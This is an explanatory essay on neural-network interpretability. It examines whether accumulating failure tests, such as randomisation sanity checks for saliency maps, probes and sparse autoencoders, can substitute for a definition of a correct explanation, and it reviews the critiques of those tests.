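# Can accumulating failure tests substitute for a definition of a correct explanation?

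## Why explanations of neural networks are checked by failure tests

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on example data. People design the training procedure, but they do not write the steps by which the trained network turns a photograph into the label "bird". In almost all cases they do not know what those steps are, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

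An interpretability method is a procedure that takes a trained network and returns an explanation of what it computes or why it gave a particular output. Researchers have produced many of these methods without agreeing on what would make an explanation correct. Instead of a definition, they often use failure tests, also called sanity checks, which every correct explanation must pass. Failing a test counts against a method, but passing does not prove the method right. Researchers can add a test whenever they find a new kind of failure, which raises the question of whether a growing set of tests could eventually substitute for a definition.

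### The main kinds of method

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each part of an input (a pixel, a word) by how much it mattered to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if that part changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is the pair (w₁, w₂), which is a fair account of what the two inputs do. Real networks are far from linear, and different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Even a good map shows only which inputs mattered, not how the network used them.

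A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property of a network's input, such as whether a word is a noun. The probe makes this prediction from the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce while it processes the input. If the probe succeeds, the information is recoverable from the activations, but the network may not use it.

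Single units in a neural network often respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have units by letting features share units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate these features. It approximates a list of activations h as Dz, where D is a learned dictionary of directions and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in z. A person or another model then writes a description of each feature from the inputs that activate it. According to *DECODE* (2026), dictionaries typically hold between 16,384 and 262,144 features. The reconstruction loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting a 16-million-feature dictionary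 into OpenAI's GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour. For instance, when a small language model has read A B C A B and should predict C, one component writes information about each token (a word or piece of a word) into the next position, and a second component uses that information to find what followed B last time. Researchers call a circuit "necessary" if disabling it damages the behaviour, and "sufficient" if disabling everything else does not. Both tests are about which components matter, so a circuit could pass them even if the researchers were wrong about what each component does. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

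In the last kind of method, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where", the researcher proposes an algorithm and then searches the network for internal states that play the roles of its variables. For example, the proposal might be that a network that adds three numbers first computes and stores the sum of the first two, then adds the third. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then repeats the first run with the state that should hold the stored sum copied in from the second. The algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such swaps in which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. It depends on which swaps are made. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) observes that swapping an input's states with its own reduces IIA to an ordinary check of outputs. *Finding Alignments Between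 Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to search by gradient descent for where a variable is stored, even when it is distributed over many units, and reported one alignment with an IIA of 100%.

Work on alignment comes closest to a success criterion, a condition sufficient to show that an explanation is correct. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) states that a researcher may call an algorithm a faithful interpretation of a network when the algorithm's causal workings are an abstraction of the network's. But this holds relative to a particular alignment, which the researcher has to supply or search for.

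### Faithful explanations, plausible explanations and the missing answer key

An explanation of a neural network is faithful if it matches what the network computes, and plausible if it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often confusing the two. They gave the example of a judge who reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the forecast. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation.

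An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the system decides. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) imagine a system whose explanation is both. If they replaced the system with one that decides differently but kept the explanation, the explanation would be as convincing as before but no longer faithful. A useful explanation can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, but they would learn nothing true about how the model decides.

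Machine learning researchers usually measure error by comparing a model's outputs with known answers, such as the labels on a test set of photographs. Explanations generally have no such answer key, because the network's real reasoning is what the explanation method is supposed to reveal. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to grade its explanations, they would not need the explanations.

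Human judgement cannot safely serve as the standard, even for simple tasks, because networks solve problems in ways people would not. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identify a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it. A human annotator asked to mark the relevant pixels would mark the fish, so a faithful map would score lower for highlighting the fingers. Sharkey and colleagues also mention a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. Building networks so that the answer is known in advance partly solves the problem, but Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that knowing which features matter in a toy dataset is not the same as knowing which ones the network relied on.

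The numerical scores researchers have devised for faithfulness have the same difficulty. Checking whether a score measures faithfulness would also require knowing the correct explanation, a problem Hedström and colleagues call the Challenge of Unverifiability. In their illustration, two scores rank three attribution methods on the same network, and the plain gradient ranks best on one score and worst on the other. The problem also arises for SAE features, where *DECODE* describes the available metrics as surrogate signals that can disagree about the same explanation.

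### The state of the foundations

The field is still in this position. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues, a group that included researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote that current methods for dividing a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. They added that there is still no satisfying formal definition of a "feature", which is what SAEs are meant to find. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues reported that the field still lacked widely accepted standards for evaluation. They listed as an open question whether explanations of a network's mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

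Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field should put foundations ahead of new methods. They say there is no consensus even on what counts as an explanation. They had a language model read 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as containing any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. These figures are rough, since the model agreed with human readers on 88% of 25 spot checks, but errors at that rate could not explain such a wide gap.

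Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning did well enough without theory because it had a clear signal of progress, since anyone could see prediction errors falling. Research on explanations has no comparable measure, and failure tests are largely an attempt to get some signal of progress without one.

### Necessary conditions and the edge detector

A condition is necessary for correctness if every correct explanation meets it, and sufficient if every explanation that meets it is correct. A failure test checks a necessary condition, and researchers can often state one without knowing what the correct explanation is.

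The standard example is the edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps for a widely used image classifier and found some of them strikingly similar. When the classifier labels a photograph "bird" and the edge detector outlines the bird, a viewer readily takes the outline for the reason behind the label. But the edge detector's only input is the photograph, so its output would be identical if the classifier were replaced by one that labels everything "teapot". The output therefore cannot be an explanation of the classifier.

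The condition here is that an explanation must use information about the network it explains, and hardly anyone disputes it. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this dependence by comparing trained networks with randomised ones. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticises that test but accepts that nobody should use a method whose output is independent of the model.

The condition is clearly not sufficient either. A procedure could add up all of a network's weights and use the total to scatter dots over the photograph. The dots would move when the weights changed, but they would explain nothing about the network. When an incorrect explanation or method passes a failure test in this way, the result is a false pass.

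### The strategy as an argument

Put together, the practice amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. List conditions that any correct explanation must meet, whatever that explanation turns out to be.
2. Discard every method that fails one of them.
3. When a new kind of failure comes to light, state the condition it violates, add that condition to the list, and test again.
4. Trust the methods that survive, and trust them more as the list grows.

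Adebayo and colleagues note that every method's output is unaffected by some changes to the data or the model. If the output stays the same under a change that should matter for the task, "we can safely reject the method". They expected others to add further tests. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) added diagnostic controls to two ways of extracting meaning from language models. Both had looked plausible under the standard tools, but the controls showed that their underlying assumptions did not hold. Hedström and colleagues give the rationale for such tests, though they were judging scores for explanations rather than the explanations themselves. Without ground truth, one cannot check that a procedure does what it should, but one can describe behaviour it should not exhibit and look for that.

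People seem to act on something like step 4, though few state it so plainly and Adebayo and colleagues do not assert it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist for attribution methods, calls for the result of at least one randomisation check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and a statement of which known failure modes might apply. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Thirteen had relied on sanity checks to evaluate their explanations, and fifteen said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty. The sample is small, but it suggests that many users get most of their assurance from a passed check.

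The steps differ in logical strength. If every correct explanation meets a condition, then an explanation that does not meet it is incorrect. This inference is valid and resembles Karl Popper's account of science as a series of attempted refutations. Inferring that an explanation is correct because it has passed every test so far is not valid, as the scattered dots show. Write C for the set of correct explanations and Sₙ for the set that passes the first n tests. If the tests are sound, C lies inside Sₙ for every n. Each new test leaves Sₙ the same or makes it smaller, but Sₙ may never come close to C. Step 4 therefore needs support from outside the logic, and it depends on three things.

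For this strategy to work, failing a test must show that an explanation is wrong. If a test is flawed, a correct explanation can fail it (a false fail) and be discarded. Hedström and colleagues report that strong claims that some method fails are regularly followed by rebuttals. Jacovi and Goldberg see a deeper problem. An explanation loses information because it simplifies, so it will differ from what the network does on some input. Applied strictly, the tests would eventually reject every explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness measured by degrees, which is sensible, but a graded test no longer refutes an explanation outright, as step 2 requires.

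A method must also pass failure tests without having been fitted to them. When the tests are public, fitting can happen without cheating. If developers try many variants of a method and publish the ones that pass, those passes are weaker evidence than they appear. Schuff and colleagues found a similar problem on a public leaderboard for question-answering systems that give explanations, where the automatic scores became less informative about quality the more they were used as targets.

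Finally, the set of surviving explanations must shrink towards the correct ones. A suite can grow for years by adding tests that reject only what earlier tests had already rejected, and it can keep missing the same kind of wrong explanation throughout. Another 2026 paper titled *Position*, on causal claims about network internals, reviews common validation measures and identifies what each leaves untested. For example, if copying activations from one run into another changes the output, the components involved have some effect, but it may travel through a parallel pathway that the proposed circuit leaves out.

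Barez and colleagues describe successive attempts to explain small networks trained on the operations of mathematical groups, such as combining two rearrangements of a set of objects. One team explained the learned algorithm in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader account that included them. These explanations may be converging on a correct one, but the first also came from careful reverse engineering, and no test available in 2023 showed that it was provisional.

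## Comparing trained networks with randomised ones

Adebayo and colleagues used the edge detector example to design two experiments for testing any attribution method. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and the second trains a new network on data with shuffled labels. If a method's maps stay the same, they cannot be showing what the original network learned. Researchers have since adapted the idea to probes and sparse autoencoders, changing both what they randomise and what they compare.

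### Attribution maps in 2018

For the first experiment, Adebayo and colleagues mainly used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on a large collection of photographs. They randomised the weights nearest the output and recomputed the attribution maps, then did the same one block further down, continuing until the network had no learned weights left after 17 stages. In a second version they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They compared each new map with the original map of the same photograph, by eye and with several numerical measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels have the same order of importance in both maps and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

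The second experiment used smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits or clothing. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2. The networks memorised these labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. To show why this matters, they gave the example of someone randomly reassigning the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans. If the explanations did not change, they would have nothing to do with how scans relate to diagnoses.

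The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of the important regions. Guided BackProp failed. It works like the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each step back through the network. Its maps of a bird barely changed, even for the fully random network. With shuffled labels, its maps changed but still marked most of the digit as relevant. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided BackProp map, also failed.

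For two other methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. One method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The other, integrated gradients, does something similar with gradients collected along a path from a blank image to the real one. The outline of the bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation reflected this when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label. But randomisation soon scrambled the signs, and when they were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues explained the surviving outline by showing that multiplying an image by random numbers leaves its structure visible, especially if the background is zero.

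They concluded that methods that fail are unsuitable for tasks such as debugging a model, and that looking at the maps is a poor way to identify those methods. They also noted that a random network's architecture still affects how it processes images, so a map that ignores the weights might still reflect something about the architecture. They did not want the paper read as a verdict on existing methods, and later critics disputed whether failing the tests is a reason to reject a method.

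### Probes on a network that has learned nothing

Researchers tend to compare a probe's accuracy with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why that comparison can mislead. The researchers replaced all the weights in BERT, a widely used language model, with random numbers and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a probe on these averages to predict whether the review was positive or negative. The probe did better than guessing on sentences it had not seen, although the randomised network had learned nothing about films or English.

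They also deliberately made the mistake of looking for correlations between sentiment and the main directions of variation in each layer, and found some with p-values below 0.05. Anyone who checks enough correlations will find a few that look significant by luck, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons removes them. The harder cases are results well above chance but no better than a random network's. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can probably learn that sentences containing "awful" tend to be negative.

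The researchers' remedy is to make B random copies of the network, apply the whole method to each, and count how many copies do at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies the smallest possible value is 0.0099, and with 20 it is 0.048, which is just enough to reach the usual threshold.

They used 100 random copies in three experiments. In the first, on 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing. No layer was significantly better than the random copies, although the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. In the second, probes predicted parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language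 model, and its final layers did clearly better than those of the random copies.

Despite the second result, the other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. As *The Dead Salmons* points out, much of this information is already in each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the input, and it remains after passing through random layers. Comparing the trained network with random copies therefore measures what the trained layers add to that information. This comparison is suitable for testing whether the network computes parts of speech, but not whether the information is present.

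The choice of what to randomise also matters. In the geography experiment, the copies kept Pythia's trained embeddings, and only the later layers were random. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. So the baseline kept a good deal of geography that the model had learned. Randomising the embeddings too would test a different claim and would presumably show a larger effect.

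### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Explanations from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are hard to compare directly, because SAEs trained on two different networks produce two dictionaries of many thousands of features, with no obvious way to match them up. Researchers usually report a set of scores, so in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined whether the scores would fall when the network was random.

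The researchers used five Pythia language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained SAEs on the normal model and on three random versions. The first had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The second was the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third was the model before its first step of training, which Pythia's developers had published. As a control, they also gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token produced a different input each time it appeared.

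To score the SAEs, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each and had a language model describe them. They then gave the language model passages with certain words marked, and it judged from the description whether the feature was active on those words. Chance on this task is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million made little difference. The description score was also a poor guide to the SAE's quality. When Heap and colleagues used an SAE with a very small dictionary on the one-billion-weight model, reconstruction became clearly worse, but the description score stayed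 about the same.

The features from random networks mostly responded to single words or pieces of words. One feature in a randomised model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model wrongly described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which sounds like an abstract concept.

Random networks may have such features because they preserve sparse structure already present in their input. Suppose the list of numbers x entering a layer has the sparse form x = Dz that an SAE is trained to find. Multiplying x by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the dictionary but not the coefficients z, so an SAE could still find them. Real networks are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random nonlinear networks also preserve sparse structure and may add to it. They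 left open whether preserving or adding sparse structure matters more in language models. In either case, much of what the SAE finds could come from the text, in which each word appears only occasionally.

As Heap and colleagues acknowledge, a random network does pass on the identity of words, and the SAE may describe this faithfully. It would therefore be wrong to say that the SAE had failed to explain the random network. But a high score is not evidence that the network had learned the concept in the description.

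SAEs did find different features in the trained and random models, though the average score did not show this. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is low if the feature responds to one token and high if it responds to many. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the random versions it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Some features of the trained 6.9-billion-weight model responded to many different tokens and still had descriptions that fitted them well, which is what one would hope to see from an abstract concept.

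So SAEs would arguably pass the 2018 test, which requires an explanation to change when the weights are scrambled. The problem was with the score, but entropy could not simply replace it, because the control also had consistently high entropy even though its features were nearly impossible to describe. A measure can distinguish trained networks from random ones without measuring whether an explanation is right.

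### Randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes the coefficients z, and so determines when each feature is active. The decoder is the dictionary D. Korznikov and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs score well because they have learned meaningful features, then SAEs with random parts should score much worse. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

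- In the **frozen decoder**, the directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns.
- In the **frozen encoder**, the encoder's directions are random and stay fixed, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- In the **soft-frozen decoder**, the decoder's directions start out random and can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

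They trained all of these on activations from two layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. The dictionaries had 73,728 features for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Most of the detailed results are for SAEs with about 160 features active at a time.

The researchers used four main measures. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o-mini write a description of a feature, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the feature (50 did). In probing, they picked the feature most associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment or a programming language, and measured how well it predicted that concept. In causal editing, they swapped feature values between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo. After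 a good edit, the model's answers place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language of Paris.

The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the baseline editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The paper does not specify which baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, but its main text gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. The soft-frozen decoder also has the best explained variance of the three baselines, 0.79 against 0.85 for the trained SAEs. The following results are for one type of SAE (BatchTopK) in layer 12 of Gemma.

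| | Explained variance | Probing (best feature) | Probing (best five) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline in the table comes close to full training on every measure. The frozen decoder does well on probing but poorly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does well on editing but poorly on probing. Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations, so this baseline is not completely random. With directions drawn uniformly, it scored 0.67 on probing.

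"Match" is too strong for the results as a whole. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with frozen ones over both Gemma layers and the Llama layer, with three training runs each, making 30 comparisons per measure. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on causal editing. Also, with only three runs, the lack of a significant gap is weak evidence that no gap exists.

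Some of the close results on causal editing also mean little because the trained SAEs scored about the same as an edit that does nothing. The editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51. In Llama, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. Of the three layers tested, editing clearly worked only in layer 12 of Gemma.

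### How much a nearly frozen decoder can learn

The strongest results in the abstract depend on the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters how random this baseline is. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If r is the random starting direction, a decoder direction at the limit has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can choose u freely, so d can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that had nothing to do with its starting point. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02. A cosine of 0.6 would be a very strong alignment by comparison.

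Korznikov and colleagues defend the baseline by calculating that an arbitrary feature's direction has a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of lying within cosine 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions. The soft-frozen decoder therefore almost certainly cannot represent such a feature exactly with a single direction. But the bound does not apply to partial alignment, which could be good enough for editing.

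Their own results suggest that the permitted movement matters. In layer 12 of Gemma, a decoder with uniformly drawn, fixed directions scored 0.56 on causal editing. When the directions could turn by up to 18 degrees (a cosine limit of 0.95), the score was 0.68. It rose to 0.71 at 26 degrees and 0.73 at 37 degrees (a limit of 0.8), about the same as with full training. Explained variance rose from 0.43 with no movement to 0.69 at 18 degrees and 0.79 at 37. Most of the improvement comes from the first 18 degrees, so small movements seem to contain much of what the decoder learns. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that the editing score stays fairly stable as they tighten the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, and take this as a sign that the score is insensitive to learning, but it falls to 0.56 when the decoder is completely frozen.

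Ordinary SAEs do not move very far early in training either. In one run, Korznikov and colleagues found that after a tenth of training most directions still had cosines near 0.8 with their starting points, while explained variance had already reached 0.82, close to its final value of 0.86. They call this lazy training and chose the 0.8 limit partly because of it. But that limit gives the soft-frozen decoder about as much freedom as an ordinary SAE uses in the first tenth of its training, when most of the improvement in reconstruction happens. The summary on the discussion page for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes the key components of all three baselines as "never trained", which is not true of the soft-frozen decoder.

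A second difficulty is that probing and interpretability depend mainly on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and both decoder baselines let the encoder learn. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for these measures, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, whereas the average for the fully trained SAE was 0.90. On probing, it scored 0.64 against the trained SAE's 0.72.

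The probing result is still a useful warning. Guessing scores 0.5, so a random encoder achieves more than half of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is because the dictionary is so large. Among tens of thousands of random features, some will happen to correlate with almost any concept, and the probing score is based on the best one. A researcher who reported 0.72 without this baseline would be crediting the SAE with something a large random dictionary does nearly as well.

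Korznikov and colleagues also respond to the objection that SAE features might be meaningful in groups even if they are not meaningful individually. When the probe could use the best five features, the gap between the fully trained SAE and its best baseline ranged from 3% to 8%, which they consider too small to support the objection. They also note that people who use SAEs usually label and edit features individually. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure, instead of treating the comparison as a single pass or fail.

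### Rebuilding the test for each new method

All of these experiments rely on the same condition, that evidence a method has explained what a network learned should disappear, or at least get much weaker, without the learning. The edge detector violates this condition. Yet researchers had to devise a new version of the test for each family of methods. For attribution maps, they scrambled the classifier and compared pictures. For probes, they compared accuracies and had to decide whether to scramble the embeddings. For SAEs, they compared average scores, first with a random network and then with a random SAE. *The Dead Salmons* lists similar findings for circuits and for methods that align a proposed algorithm with a network's internal states, which can also succeed on random networks.

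In each case, researchers relied on a sign of success that random systems could also produce, at least in part. In 2018 that sign was a convincing picture, and later it was an accuracy well above chance or a high interpretability score. Knowing about the earlier failures did not prevent the later ones, because a test written for pictures doesn't specify how to score a dictionary. For failure tests to accumulate into something like a definition, the list has to include a general principle, and someone has to translate it correctly for each new method.

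The test's result depends on the size of the network and the kind of data as well as on the method, so a method that passes in one setting may fail in another. Heap and colleagues report that in 2023 Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs on trained and random single-layer transformers and found that interpretability scores separated the two well. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks among their own smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. An earlier study by Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, does not correspond to a rare item in the input the way an unusual word does.

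When a random system scores as well as a trained one, the score by itself is not evidence of learned computation. The explanations of the trained system may still be true, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that SAEs may still capture real information about trained models. When the trained system scores better, researchers can rule out the particular random system they compared it with. *The Dead Salmons* calls this a low bar. The final layers of Pythia-160m cleared it on geography, but, as with any probe result, the model may never use the information. A wrong description of an SAE feature could also clear it if the feature exists only in trained networks and the description is roughly right about when the feature is active.

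## When a failed test does not refute the method

A failed test rules out a method only if a correct explanation would have passed. To judge whether an attribution map "stayed the same" after randomisation, researchers have to choose a similarity measure, the layers to randomise, and a network trained on some task. Any of these choices can cause a failure that has nothing to do with the method, an instance of what philosophers of science call Duhem's problem. Between 2018 and 2024, several groups examined the randomisation tests and found that all three choices had affected which methods passed.

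### Signs, blank pixels and text

The first dispute was about integrated gradients. Before their better-known paper, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that networks with random weights produce maps similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied that for integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent, the similarity came from the way the maps were compared. The method gives pixel i the score

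(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average gradient for pixel i on the path from x′ to x),

where x is the image and x′ is a baseline, in this case a black image. A pixel that is black in the image therefore scores exactly zero, whatever the network does. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, are black.

Any two maps of the same digit share these zeros. If the researcher also drops the signs of the scores, the zeros become the lowest values in both maps, which raises the rank correlation. Suppose a share p of the positions are zero in both maps and the other values are positive and unrelated. For large maps, the rank correlation is then about 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²), which is 0.86 when half the positions are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Almost any pair of networks would therefore have produced the workshop paper's correlations of nearly 1.

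When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomized the output layer. It stayed above zero because each score includes the pixel's brightness as a factor. Two maps made by multiplying the same digit by unrelated random numbers have an average correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

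Adebayo and colleagues responded to these concerns in the later paper by reporting results both with and without signs. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the experiment had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, not that they had shown it to be trustworthy. They also agreed that people look at pictures rather than correlations, and that a carelessly made picture can hide what the scores contain.

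In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the brightness term by computing integrated gradients with and without the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). On photographs, maps with the factor were about twice as similar to the originals after randomisation as maps without it. On film-review sentences classified by BERT, both versions changed almost completely. For text, the researchers sum the scores along each token's embedding to get one score per token. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel in this sum, and an embedding has no visible outline to preserve. The researchers concluded that the results for images do not carry over to text.

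Part of that contrast probably comes from using different measures for images and text. The main comparison used a measure of visual structure for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used rank correlation for both, the correlation fell to about zero for images too, with or without the brightness term. So the same image maps passed or failed depending on the measure.

Researchers still run into this problem. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of explanations for Earth-system models, avoids the usual rank correlation because the many near-zero scores would inflate it. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares one method's maps before and after randomisation. The top tenth of image patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give, even though the maps' cosine similarity of 0.963 suggests that almost nothing changed.

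### Why noise scores well

A bad choice of measure can also let a useless method pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index (SSIM), one of the measures used in 2018. SSIM compares two maps patch by patch. For a pair of patches with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂,

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c)] × [(2σ₁₂ + k) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + k)],

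where c and k are small constants. In a randomisation test, a low SSIM counts in the method's favour. If the means and variances are fixed, the result depends only on the covariance, which is high when the two patches are bright and dark in the same places. Binder and colleagues assume that it is not negative on average. The lowest score then comes at zero covariance, where the second factor shrinks to k / (σ₁² + σ₂² + k).

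For example, suppose the maps are scaled from 0 to 1, so k is normally 0.0009, and the two patches have equal means and a variance of 0.04 each. A covariance of 0.02 gives an SSIM of 0.51, and zero covariance gives 0.01.

Random noise has zero covariance with everything, so a procedure that ignores the network and fills the map with random numbers gets the best possible score. Binder and colleagues proved the same for rank correlation and for a normalised squared error. The randomisation test fails an edge detector, whose map is the same every time, and passes a noise generator, whose map is always different, though neither uses the network.

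Running a noise generator twice on the same network would easily expose it, but this check would not work on gradients, which come out the same each time. In deep networks, however, gradients vary from pixel to pixel almost as noise does, which lowers their similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test cannot separate the effect of randomising the network from the amount of noise in the method. This casts doubt on the gradient's good results in 2018, at least as evidence that it is better than competing methods.

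### How much a faithful map should change

Binder and colleagues had started from a conflict between two kinds of test. In an occlusion test, researchers cover the regions that a map marks as most important and measure how much the network's confidence falls. Binder and colleagues did this with 1,000 photographs and three image classifiers, replacing up to 30 patches per photograph with blurred copies. Guided BackProp did much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time. In the randomisation test, the two gradient methods did better. Several of the researchers had invented LRP, so they too were defending their own method, but their explanation of the conflict does not depend on LRP.

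Suppose a researcher randomises only the upper layers, g, of a network g(φ(x)), while the lower layers, φ, keep their learned weights. If φ does not respond to some pixel, g(φ(x)) cannot respond to it either, whatever g is. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised an image classifier above its twelfth layer, grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant, while a golf flagstick and the outline of a fish still mattered.

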